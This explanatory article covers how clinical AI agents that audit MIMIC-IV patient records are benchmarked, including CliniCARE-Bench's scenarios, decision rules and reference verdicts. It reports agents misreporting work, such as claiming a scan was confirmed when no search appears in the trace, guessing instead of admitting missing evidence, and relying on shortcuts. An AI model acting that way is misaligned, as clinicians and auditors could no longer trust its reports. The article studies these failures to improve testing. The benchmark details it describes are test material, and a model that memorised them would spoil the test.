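# Clinical AI agents that are right for the wrong reasons: testing how they use patient records

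## What a clinical agent does with a patient record

A clinical AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with software that lets it search patients' medical records. When someone asks it about a patient, the agent plans a search, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and writes an answer that cites the entries it relied on. Such an agent can do clinical audits, which are retrospective checks of a record against a stated clinical question or standard. For example, it might check whether the team treating a patient for sepsis followed the protocol, or whether a patient with dangerously high potassium got calcium before the other drugs.

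People do this work now, and it is slow. Clinical researchers do a similar job, chart review, which Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) describe in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* as expensive, manual and error-prone even with software to help. They spent eight months building a review tool with seven cancer research teams. The clinicians knew where in the notes to look and which notes to trust, but in twelve of fourteen tasks they had trouble getting a language model to do the same.

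Anyone testing an agent wants to know whether its answer is right and whether it reached that answer by reading what a careful reviewer would have read. The second is hard to judge without some idea of what a record contains.

### The longitudinal record

A longitudinal record is everything a health system holds on one patient across visits and years. It includes free text and coded data, such as diagnoses, laboratory values and medication orders. An auditor has to know how and why staff produce each kind of entry, because the methods and purposes differ. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes them in detail for one hospital in Boston.

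Diagnosis codes in the record are produced for billing. Trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 codes per hospital stay from the International Classification of Diseases, in an order that only roughly follows importance. A code for kidney failure is therefore second-hand evidence. It reflects a coder's reading of the notes and applies to the whole stay rather than to a particular hour or day.

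A patient record includes both medication orders, which show what a doctor asked for, and an administration record, which shows whether the patient got the drug. Nurses create the administration record by scanning one barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine. Orders and administration records can differ because doctors cancel orders and patients refuse pills.

Laboratory values are more direct, but even they can mislead about what clinicians knew and when. Clinicians waiting on a bacterial culture usually get interim results, but the Boston dataset keeps only the final interpretation. An auditor checking whether doctors narrowed an antibiotic soon enough therefore cannot see which interim results they had at the time.

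Patient records also contain free text. A discharge summary describes the patient's history and hospital stay, while a radiology report gives the reason for a scan, the findings and the radiologist's interpretation. Clinicians also write daily progress notes, often copying text from the previous day's note. The same sentence on five consecutive days may therefore record only one observation, and a diagnosis ruled out on Tuesday can still appear in Friday's note.

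One event can also have several timestamps. A scan has one for the order, one for when the patient was in the scanner, and one for the report. A bedside measurement has one for the time it applies to and a later one for when staff validated it. Many audit questions depend on a window of hours, so an agent that picks the wrong timestamp can get the wrong answer from accurate data.

Gaps are probably the worst problem in a patient record, because they are so easy to mistake for facts. The Boston hospital introduced its barcode system between 2014 and 2016, so a patient from 2012 may have no drug administration records even if staff gave them medication. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, much of the difficulty arises because hospitals keep records for billing and care, which often leaves the value a reviewer needs implicit or inconsistently described.

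### MIMIC-IV

Because real patient records are confidential, many tests of clinical agents use the same source, MIMIC-IV (the fourth Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a de-identified copy of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024), released in October 2024, covers patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2022. It includes 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 ICU stays, and 141,175 of its 364,627 patients have only emergency visits.

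Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CliniCARE-Bench*, a benchmark for clinical audit, on this data. They count about 331,000 discharge summaries, 2.3 million radiology reports and 900 million rows of structured data. If each summary covers one hospital stay, roughly four in ten stays have no discharge summary. This is likely in part because they used notes released in January 2023, before the stays from 2020 to 2022 were added to the main dataset in July 2024.

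All the data in MIMIC-IV come from one hospital, with its own habits and software. The records are also only partly longitudinal. They include some laboratory tests and a few measurements, such as blood pressure and weight, from outpatient visits, but the only free text is discharge summaries and radiology reports. A test on MIMIC-IV can therefore show little about how an agent handles years of clinic letters or progress notes full of pasted text.

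De-identification also removes information that an audit may need. Johnson and colleagues shifted every date into the years 2100 to 2200, by a different amount for each patient. Intervals within a patient's record are unchanged, but a user can place the true date of an admission only within a range of about three years. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell whether a patient arrived before or after a new guideline took effect.

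In the free text, algorithms replaced anything that looked identifying with underscores, and the MIMIC team removed the sections on social history and discharge instructions. In one CliniCARE-Bench scenario, the agent has to find the cause of a patient's repeated admissions. One possible answer is unstable housing, which a doctor would normally record under social history. The cancer researchers who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues generally found identified notes more reliable, because automatic redaction at their own institution had often removed landmark dates. The MIMIC team deliberately did no data cleaning, so that the data would reflect a real clinical dataset, and users should expect some implausible values.

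Researchers can get MIMIC-IV through PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, after they register as credentialed users, complete training in research with human data and sign a data use agreement that forbids sharing the data with third parties. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) applies this rule to language models. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that the provider does not keep the data, train on it or let employees read it, and PhysioNet strongly recommends running models on their own machines instead. This makes testing harder because companies offer many of the strongest models only through their own servers, and PhysioNet will not vouch for any provider.

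### One question, from request to report

CliniCARE-Bench includes a seemingly simple question: did this patient receive a CT or MRI scan during a particular ICU stay? Suppose the patient recovered enough to move from the ICU to an ordinary ward but returned to the ICU three days later, and the question is about the second stay.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the record itself. Software called a harness runs its searches and structures its report. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools, which are named functions with inputs to fill in. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request such as "list the ICU stays for this admission". The harness runs the request against the database, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and waits for another call. Here, "agent" means a language model that plans its own steps and calls tools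 in this way.

The first call returns two ICU stays with their entry and exit times. The second, for radiology orders, returns a CT of the head from the first stay and a CT of the abdomen ordered at 21:50 on the second evening of the second stay. Answering yes at this point would be premature, because Chatrath and colleagues specify in the question that an order alone does not settle the matter where a radiology report is available. Doctors cancel scans, and some patients become too unstable to move.

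So the agent makes a third call, for radiology reports, and finds one for the abdominal CT, timed at 23:20, with a radiologist's findings. It compares the times with the start and end of the second stay. Then it answers yes in its report and gives the identifiers of the ICU stay, the order and the radiology report so that a clinician can look them up.

If the agent had found no scan, it would have had to check further, because an empty search might mean that nobody ordered a scan, that the orders are missing from the data, or that the agent searched the wrong dates. Under the benchmark's criteria, the answer is "no" only if the log of orders for that stay is present and complete, or if it shows nothing beyond simpler imaging such as X-rays and ultrasound. The benchmark has two verdicts besides "yes" and "no" for questions that the record cannot settle, such as when an order was cancelled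 and there is no report.

The harness logs everything the agent does, and a reviewer can replay the resulting trace step by step. The trace holds the agent's searches, computations and final report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, also counts the model's reasoning as part of the trace. Chatrath and colleagues leave out that private reasoning and judge only what an outsider could observe. Their definition is more useful for an audit, because a hospital can check whether an agent opened a radiology report but has no comparable way to check the model's reasoning when it did.

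A benchmark of an agent therefore evaluates the model and its harness together, as Anthropic points out. The whole configuration, including the prompts and tools, is usually called the system. Chatrath and colleagues ran commercial models in their makers' own harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) and models with published weights in opencode, an open-source harness. All the models had the same tools for the same records, a library of clinical guidelines and a protected space for running calculations, but no access to the web.

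Those tools open one patient's record at a time and sort it by clinical category, such as medications or imaging. Hospital software often retrieves records in a similar way through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that gives items like laboratory results and medication orders a common format and lets programs request them from one another. CliniCARE-Bench imitates this kind of access without implementing the standard, but agents in MedAgentBench use FHIR itself. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) describes MedAgentBench.

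### How this differs from a medical examination

Language models first became known in medicine for doing well on examination questions. A typical question describes a 58-year-old man with two hours of chest pain, gives his blood pressure and electrocardiogram, and lists five possible diagnoses. An examiner has already selected the facts, so a model needs only the prompt and what it learned during training.

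The question about the scan gives the agent only a patient number, a stay number and a request. The agent has to work out what would count as proof, find it among thousands of entries that nobody selected for the purpose, and decide when it has searched enough. Medical knowledge helps but is not enough, because a model that knows a great deal about CT scans could still count one from the wrong ICU stay.

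An examination also promises that an answer exists. A medical record makes no such promise.

### Scoring the outcome and scoring the process

The simplest way to grade an agent is by outcome. For software agents in general, the outcome is the state of the world after the agent finishes. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. An audit agent doesn't change the patient record, so its outcome is its verdict. A grader compares this with a reference verdict, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct.

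Outcome scoring is easy to do and hard to dispute, but for the invented patient it would miss a flawed method. An agent that stopped at the order for the abdominal CT would have answered yes and earned the same mark as one that went on to read the report. For a patient whose scan was cancelled at the last minute, only the second agent is likely to answer correctly.

In process scoring, a grader reads the trace to check whether the agent retrieved the radiology report, looked at the correct stay, or mistook an order for a completed scan. The grader needs the trace because an agent can write in its final report that it confirmed the scan when the log contains no such search. Chatrath and colleagues score the process separately from the verdict because a sound investigation may still end in a wrong verdict through one local error of interpretation. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg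 Estévez and Kather (2026) also argue that final outputs alone are not enough, and that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning and the safety of the process too.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance which steps were necessary. Anthropic warns that automatic checks are brittle when an agent does something valid that the check's author did not expect. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Audits can go wrong in the same way. For example, the discharge summary might describe the abdominal CT findings in full, and an agent might cite that and never open the radiology report. Whether this is a shortcut or a reasonable way to confirm a scan is a clinical judgement, and in CliniCARE-Bench a board of clinicians wrote the lists of required and forbidden steps.

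## Evidence that correct medical answers can rest on faulty reasoning

An agent that answers "yes" about the scan in the second ICU stay is correct, but may be correct for the wrong reasons. People use that phrase for three different problems, and finding each one requires a different observation.

One problem is that a correct answer can be unsupported. If the agent cites the head CT from the first stay, its "yes" is true, but that scan doesn't support it. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the cited report's time with the dates of the stay.

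Another is an invalid shortcut, such as stopping at the order for the abdominal CT, which may show up only in the trace.

An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons the agent gives are not what produced its answer. For example, an agent asked whether a patient had a scan might open the right radiology report and cite it accurately, even though it would have answered "yes" for any patient with a long ICU stay, because most of them get scanned. Its trace would look fine, so to find the problem a tester has to remove every sign of the scan from a copy of the record, run the agent again and see whether the answer changes.

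Most of the published evidence on these problems comes from examination questions, which are much easier to grade and alter than patient records.

### Correct choices with flawed explanations

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, and it soon matched doctors on some medical quizzes. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how the model explained its answers to 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, a quiz in which each question has a medical image and five possible answers. The researchers prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to a choice. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, answered the questions themselves and then graded each part of the model's explanation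 against the journal's own.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, and the physicians answered 77.8% correctly without looking anything up, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in 35.5% of the questions that GPT-4V got right, or about 60 of 169, the physicians found a flaw in at least one part of its explanation. The image descriptions were flawed most often, in 27.2% of correct answers, compared with 12.4% for the reasoning and 8.9% for the medical knowledge. In one case, the model correctly named malignant syphilis but failed to recognize that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, came from the same disease.

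Some of these flaws were probably small, since the grading scale had a "partially correct" level for descriptions that missed minor details. The grades are also somewhat uncertain. When Jin and colleagues recruited more physicians to regrade 34 internal medicine cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody graded the physicians' explanations, and a physician who chose the right answer may also have misread part of the image, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4V reasoned worse than people with the same score.

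The physicians checked the explanations for unsupported claims and found many, but they could not tell whether the explanations reflected how GPT-4V reached its answers. The text would look the same whether GPT-4V had misread an image and reached the right diagnosis by luck, or had recognized the condition at once and written a poor description before giving the answer it would have given anyway.

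Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) later found a similar mismatch in questions without images. For *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, they collected 500 difficult questions, and ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning each question required. Experts then graded the explanations of twelve models. The quality of a model's reasoning did not track its accuracy. MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model, received the highest reasoning score, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The paper also describes one correct answer that came from flawed reasoning, and one wrong answer from Llama-3.3-70B whose reasoning was partly correct. Grading against an expert's list of steps has a weakness, though, because a model may use a step without including it in its explanation.

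### Diagnoses without the necessary tests

A quiz supplies all the evidence, so it can't reveal shortcuts in gathering it. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that had to gather the evidence itself. The test used MIMIC-CDM, a dataset drawn from MIMIC-IV that covers 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The model started with only the history of the present illness and had to request a physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging, then decide when it had enough information to make a diagnosis.

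The team tested three models built on Meta's Llama 2, because the data use rules did not allow commercial models on outside servers. The models were less accurate when they had to request the information than when they were given all of it. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST, and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM.

The models' requests explain part of the drop. Guidelines for all four conditions recommend a physical examination, preferably first, but WizardLM requested one in only 63.9% of cases and OASST in 87.7%. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, although the patients' doctors had ordered them every time. All three models often gave a diagnosis without requesting an abdominal scan. Hager and colleagues did not penalize this, because doctors' use of imaging varies too.

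These figures cover right and wrong diagnoses together, so they don't show how often a model skipped a necessary test and was still correct. A model had good opportunities to do this with this dataset. Of the 2,400 patients, 957 had appendicitis, so a model that ordered no tests and always answered "appendicitis" would have been right for about four in ten of them. The radiologists' reports also made many of the appendicitis cases easy to diagnose, since 82.7% of the reports on these patients directly described an appendix that was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid.

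Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, correctly classified only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even with the normal range printed beside them. Scores this old are weak evidence about current models. The method is less dated, and process scoring of a clinical audit works in much the same way.

### Changing the evidence and watching the answer

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the model would have done if the evidence had been different. A careful reading of the explanation or a complete trace cannot establish this, because both cover only what the model wrote and did. Testers therefore change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. If an answer depends on a potassium value, a large enough change to that value should change the answer, while an irrelevant change, such as reordering the options in a quiz, should not.

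In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. In March and April 2025, the team gave six models both versions of these 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

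| Model | Correct on original questions | Correct on altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The medical content of each question was the same as before. A model that worked out the answer should have seen that it was missing from the options and chosen "None of the other answers". Every model did worse, and four of the six lost more than 25 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were partly matching familiar patterns.

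I think that is likely, but the test doesn't isolate it.

Choosing "None of the other answers" requires rejecting every other option, which takes more confidence than picking the best one. No doctors took the altered test for comparison. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, and developers have released much stronger models since.

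Gu and colleagues changed more things and tested newer models. Their 2025 preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, is an early version of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. The preprint covers image questions from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. The strongest models it tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all of which now have successors.

The simplest change was to remove the image. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Clinicians who reviewed the *JAMA* questions judged that most could be answered from the text alone, so the small drop there isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut. Removing an input reveals a shortcut only if the question can't be answered properly without it.

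The team therefore picked out NEJM questions that did require the image. Random guessing would score 20% on these. Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 both scored 37.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which was arguably the best behavior of the group.

The models seem to have got much of their advantage from the wrong options. When the team replaced all four with other plausible ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%. If GPT-5 had memorized the answers, its accuracy should have held up, since the correct option was still there. More likely, the original wrong options were easy to rule out from the text.

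In another variant, the team replaced one wrong option with "unknown". This is the honest choice when a question requires a missing image, and a model that chose it consistently would have scored close to zero. GPT-5's score instead rose to 42.9%, so it evidently kept guessing in many cases, with one fewer diagnosis to choose from.

Finally, the team swapped the image for one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that relies on the image should switch to the option that the new image supports, so Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to learned associations between images and answers. A more charitable explanation could be that the models relied on the written history, which still described the original patient. A doctor might also trust a detailed history over one image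 that doesn't fit it.

Any test that alters cases can produce ones that no clinician would meet. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, labels some published tests "intentional misrepresentation" or "workflow violation". A model that fails on implausible cases may still do well on real patients.

Patient records make such tests harder to build because the same fact often appears in several places. Suppose a tester deletes the radiology report for the abdominal CT and the agent still answers "yes". The agent's explanation may be unfaithful, or it may have found the scan in the discharge summary, in which case its answer is sound. The tester has to remove or change every entry that reveals the scan, and check that the edited record still makes sense. It also helps to run the agent several times on both the original and edited records,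 since its answers can vary on identical data, and to try an irrelevant edit for comparison. Even then, a changed answer shows only that the agent depended on the evidence, not that it followed each step in its explanation.

### Is the written reasoning faithful?

Few researchers have directly tested whether correct medical answers rest on faulty reasoning. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) reviewed work on medical language models and found that few studies examined how the models reason rather than how accurate they are. Those that did mostly graded the quality of the models' text.

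Gu and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing whether a model's stated reasoning contributes to its answer. The team read the models' explanations and found correct answers accompanied by descriptions of features that weren't in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, its later reasoning often built on the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini. These findings, together with the models' scores when images were missing, make it doubtful that the descriptions always contributed to the answers. The evidence is still indirect, because the team did not change a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changed.

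In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) damaged sound chains of medical reasoning in seven ways, for example by altering a number, removing a key observation or swapping two steps. They then had a language model score the damaged chains again, which tests whether the scoring detects errors. To test faithfulness instead, a researcher would give the damaged reasoning back to the original model and let it finish. If the model reached the same answer despite a crucial wrong number, its answer probably didn't depend on that step.

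The evidence that medical models give unfaithful explanations is weaker than the evidence that they make unsupported claims and skip tests. A hospital shouldn't assume that an agent's explanation is faithful, but no one has measured how often explanations are unfaithful when an agent works through a full patient record.

### Does it matter if the answer is right often enough?

One could accept this evidence and still argue that an agent's accuracy matters more than its reasoning. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. If an agent gives the right verdict in 98% of audits and human reviewers do so in 90%, a hospital that rejects the agent for its flawed reasoning will make more mistakes. GPT-4V's results in Jin and colleagues' study lend this argument some support. The model correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions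 that physicians got wrong without references, and discarding every answer with a flawed explanation would probably have removed some of those 36.

How often a shortcut gives the right answer depends on the patients. Suppose that 96 of every 100 scan orders at one hospital lead to a scan. An agent that treats an order as proof that the scan took place will be right about 96% of those patients. At another hospital, where patients are sicker and doctors cancel more scans, the figure might be 80 in 100, and the same agent's accuracy will fall to 80%. Reviewers can find this weakness in the agent's traces from the first hospital, but not in its score. Measures such as defect-free accuracy, which counts a correct verdict only if the agent took no forbidden shortcut, are meant to catch the problem before the agent is used elsewhere.

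The published figures are dramatic, but it is hard to tell from them how often this happens in practice. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models abandoned a median of 94% of their correct examination answers, but under an automated attacker that kept adapting its questions until they failed. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical examinations but reached at most 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark that uses text from real health records, case reports and consultations. Those are different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. Neither result comes from testing the same agent at one hospital and then another. The case against shortcuts therefore rests more on the logic of the example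 than on measurements of it.

The second hospital could measure accuracy again, which works well for some tasks. If software predicts which patients will miss tomorrow's appointments, for example, the hospital knows by tomorrow evening whether the predictions were right. But to check an audit verdict, somebody has to read the record, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

This is also why reviewers need the agent's reasons. A reviewer who sees only the word "yes" must either trust the agent or repeat the whole audit, but one who gets the identifier of a radiology report can check the verdict in a minute. In Jin and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose from 77.8% to 95.2% when they could look things up, which suggests how much the right material helps a competent person. Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws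 in GPT-4V's explanations, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since it comes from nine physicians with different sets of questions. But it is worrying, because when a persuasive explanation comes without checkable evidence, the reviewers who most need help may be the least able to spot its flaws.

The law can require a reviewable basis too. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on how it interprets the exemption. Software that fails this condition can still reach patients if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices. An agent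 that only audits past care, and gives no advice about a current patient, may fall outside this rule.

Reviewers and regulators need evidence that supports the answer, but they don't strictly need a faithful account of what happened inside the model. If an agent cites the right radiology report and the report settles the question, a reviewer can accept the verdict even if the agent would have said "yes" without the report. The objection that explanations need not be faithful is therefore largely correct for a single verdict that someone has checked. Unfaithfulness still matters for the next patient, whose record may contain no scan, and for all the verdicts that nobody will check.

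The objection also holds where people review the evidence regardless of what the agent concludes. For example, a hospital might use an agent to decide which charts its auditors read first. If the auditors read those charts in full and also check a random sample of the ones the agent ranked low, they can judge the agent by how many problems it finds, and its reasons matter much less. The objection holds less well for an agent that helps to treat patients, because the agent may make unsafe decisions before it reaches a correct diagnosis.

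## Writing test cases and setting the reference verdicts

To grade an agent, a tester needs cases with known answers, which patient records don't provide. Somebody has to write the question, decide in advance what would count as each answer, and work out which answer is right for each patient. A mistake at any of these steps affects the agents' scores.

CliniCARE-Bench is a good example because Chatrath and colleagues published the full rules for four of its scenarios, along with their checks on the answers. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, built the benchmark with co-authors at Emory, Vanderbilt, Stanford and the University of California, Santa Cruz. It has 25 scenarios with 30 patients each, for a total of 750 cases, and covers 14 medical specialties. Four of the 25 scenarios involve work that belongs to no single specialty, such as auditing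 a discharge. Chatrath and colleagues released the code when they announced the benchmark in August 2026 and said the patient-linked files would follow.

### From an audit question to a gradable case

Two reviewers could give different but correct answers to a sensible audit question such as "Did the team treat this patient's high potassium properly?" They would need to agree on which potassium levels count, which drug had to come first, and what to conclude if nobody recorded the time of a dose. In CliniCARE-Bench, the agent has to check that calcium was given before the treatments that lower potassium and, if potassium reached 6.5 mEq/L or more, measure how long it took to give the calcium.

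A scenario is a template that turns one such question into cases for many patients. The agent sees only the query, the question written in ordinary clinical language with blanks for the ID numbers of the patient and the admission or ICU stay. It does not see the decision rules, which set out the thresholds, time windows and exceptions that lead to each verdict.

Each scenario also has a list of required evidence, made up of three to nine MIMIC-IV tables that the agent should search and four to eleven findings that its report should either present or explicitly describe as missing. Each scenario has one to four governing policies, which are the guidelines, protocols or quality measures that reviewers use to judge the case. The agent gets the same policy library for all 25 scenarios, so it has to work out which policies apply.

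Two clinicians separately reviewed every scenario and revised the rules before any model produced a reference verdict. They also labelled each rule by its origin: a named guideline or policy, established clinical knowledge, or a choice made for the benchmark. Other testers should label their rules this way, because an agent that breaks a guideline's rule has made a clinical error, while one that breaks a benchmark's own convention may only have failed to guess it.

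Deciding how many rules to state in the query is hard. A query that includes every rule mostly tests whether the agent can follow instructions, but leaving out too many makes the agent lose marks for reasonable readings of the question. Missing rules may explain the low scores in a scenario about CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score that adds up five simple items. The sixteen systems in the August 2026 evaluation averaged 37.1% on it, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 10%. The records may instead be difficult, but with scores this low for such simple arithmetic, a tester should reread the query, rules and labels before attributing the scores to the agents.

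### The four verdicts

The agent must return one of four verdicts. "Yes" and "no" mean the record settles the question under the scenario's rules. "Lack of data" means evidence needed to answer is missing or unreliable. "Medically ambiguous" means the evidence is there but supports more than one defensible reading.

One scenario is about medication reconciliation, in which a reviewer looks for unintended changes between the drugs a patient took at home, those given in hospital and those on the discharge list. A patient who didn't come through the emergency department has no home list in MIMIC-IV, so the verdict is lack of data. Suppose another patient has all three lists, and a blood pressure drug from home is missing from the discharge list with no explanation. The doctor may have stopped it deliberately or forgotten it, so under the scenario's rules the verdict is medically ambiguous.

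For one of these patients, a clerk could ask a pharmacy for the missing list, while the other needs a clinician to look at the omission. But the boundary between the verdicts is partly a convention. A note explaining why the doctor dropped the drug would settle the second case too, so one could reasonably say that it also lacks data. Where the boundary falls affects scores because Chatrath and colleagues give no partial credit. An agent that abstains under the wrong heading gets the same accuracy score as one that guesses, although their separate measures of abstention treat the two differently.

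### A worked example: kidney injury after a CT scan

In another scenario, the agent has to decide whether ICU patients developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours of a CT scan. Doctors worry about this because the contrast dye used in some scans may harm the kidneys. Kidney injury in ICU patients has many other possible causes, so under the query's instructions, the agent must report injury that followed the scan without claiming that the scan caused it.

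The governing policy is a guideline from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international group that writes standards for kidney care. It relies on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The agent first looks for a baseline, the patient's lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is no reading from that period, it uses the value at admission. If that is missing too and the patient has documented chronic kidney disease, it estimates a baseline from a formula.

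A reading after the scan then counts as a rise if it is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. For a patient with a baseline of 0.9 mg/dL, those thresholds are 1.2 and 1.35 mg/dL, so a reading of 1.2 counts as a rise. The table applies the rules to four invented patients.

| Illustrative patient | Creatinine within 48 hours after the scan (mg/dL) | Verdict | Reason |
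|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline 0.9 | 1.1, then 1.3 | Yes | 1.3 exceeds 0.9 + 0.3 |
| B, baseline 0.9 | 1.0, then 1.1 | No | Two readings, both below 1.2 |
| C, baseline 0.9 | 1.1 only | Lack of data | A later rise remains possible |
| D, on chronic dialysis | Any values | Medically ambiguous | Dialysis also removes creatinine, so the thresholds don't apply |

One high reading shows that creatinine rose, which is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires two readings because creatinine could have risen after a normal first one. Patient C's only reading is the same as patient A's first one.

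An agent that reads only the first value will get patient A wrong. That value is 1.1, just 0.2 above the baseline, so the agent answers "no". For patient B, the first value is 1.0, so the agent answers "no" again and is correct. The rules require a search of every value in the window, but a grader who looks only at verdicts would still give the agent full marks for patient B. A test therefore needs enough patients like A to catch agents that skip the search.

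An agent can also read both values and still give the wrong answer. If patient A's creatinine was already 1.1 at admission, an agent that uses this as the baseline instead of the earlier 0.9 will set the limit at 1.4 and answer "no". Using the time of the CT order instead of the time of the scan could also shift the 48-hour window and exclude the relevant reading.

The published rules handle some unusual patients badly. A patient with stage 4 chronic kidney disease, no dialysis and two steady readings fits none of the four verdicts, because the rules exclude stage 4 disease from "no" without placing it anywhere else. The rules also treat any hemodialysis order as a sign of chronic dialysis or end-stage disease. If a patient's kidneys failed after the scan and they needed emergency dialysis, the rules, read literally, would make that patient "medically ambiguous".

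The rules also handle timing poorly. A patient whose creatinine had already reached 1.3 before the scan, and stayed there, gets a "yes" although nothing changed afterwards. Creatinine usually takes a day or more to rise after a kidney injury, so one normal reading at hour 47 is better evidence against injury than two in the first six hours. Yet the rules accept only the early pair, because a "no" requires two readings, and the query doesn't mention this requirement.

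Such cases may be rare among the 30 patients. In a scenario on long-term kidney function, Chatrath and colleagues did foresee that a patient could fit two verdicts, and specified that "no" takes precedence over "medically ambiguous". A tester can find many of these problems with little effort by inventing a dozen hard-to-classify patients and checking that each gets exactly one verdict.

### Choosing the patients

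For each scenario, Chatrath and colleagues found eligible patients in MIMIC-IV, used rough rules to sort them into likely "yes", likely "no" and likely indeterminate, and drew 30 from across the groups. This brought in more records with missing evidence, conflicting notes, unclear timing and misleading billing codes than random sampling, which would fill a benchmark with easy cases. The sorting only guided the selection, and the reference verdicts came later.

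The published error rates imply that about 150 of the 750 cases ended up with an indeterminate reference verdict, 123 for lack of data and 27 for medical ambiguity. An agent that never abstained could therefore score at most 80%. With only 27 medically ambiguous cases, about one per scenario, each case changes a system's success rate on that verdict by 3.7 percentage points. Testers can also deliberately create undecidable cases by pairing an answerable question with an unanswerable version of it.

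Because the mix of test cases is artificial, an agent's score doesn't predict how often it would be right in a hospital's ordinary audits. An agent that rarely abstains would do better where nearly every record has enough information to answer the question.

### Three models vote on the answers

Reading 750 records by hand would take clinicians a long time, so Chatrath and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read them, each in its maker's harness. Unlike the agents in the test, these models had the full specification, including the decision rules. The majority verdict became the reference verdict, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three models disagreed.

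Clinicians then checked 75 cases, three from each scenario. For each case, one clinician read the specification and the three models' reports, then gave a verdict. The reports appeared in random order, without the models' names.

| How the models voted | Cases in the benchmark | Cases checked | Clinician agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 556 | 46 | 46 (100%) |
| Two to one | 183 | 24 | 18 (75%) |
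| Three different verdicts | 11 | 5 | No majority to compare |

Overall, the clinicians agreed with the majority in 64 of 70 cases, or 91%. The sample had a larger share of disputed cases than the benchmark, and weighting the results to match the benchmark gives about 94% agreement. In all six disagreements, the clinician sided with the outvoted model.

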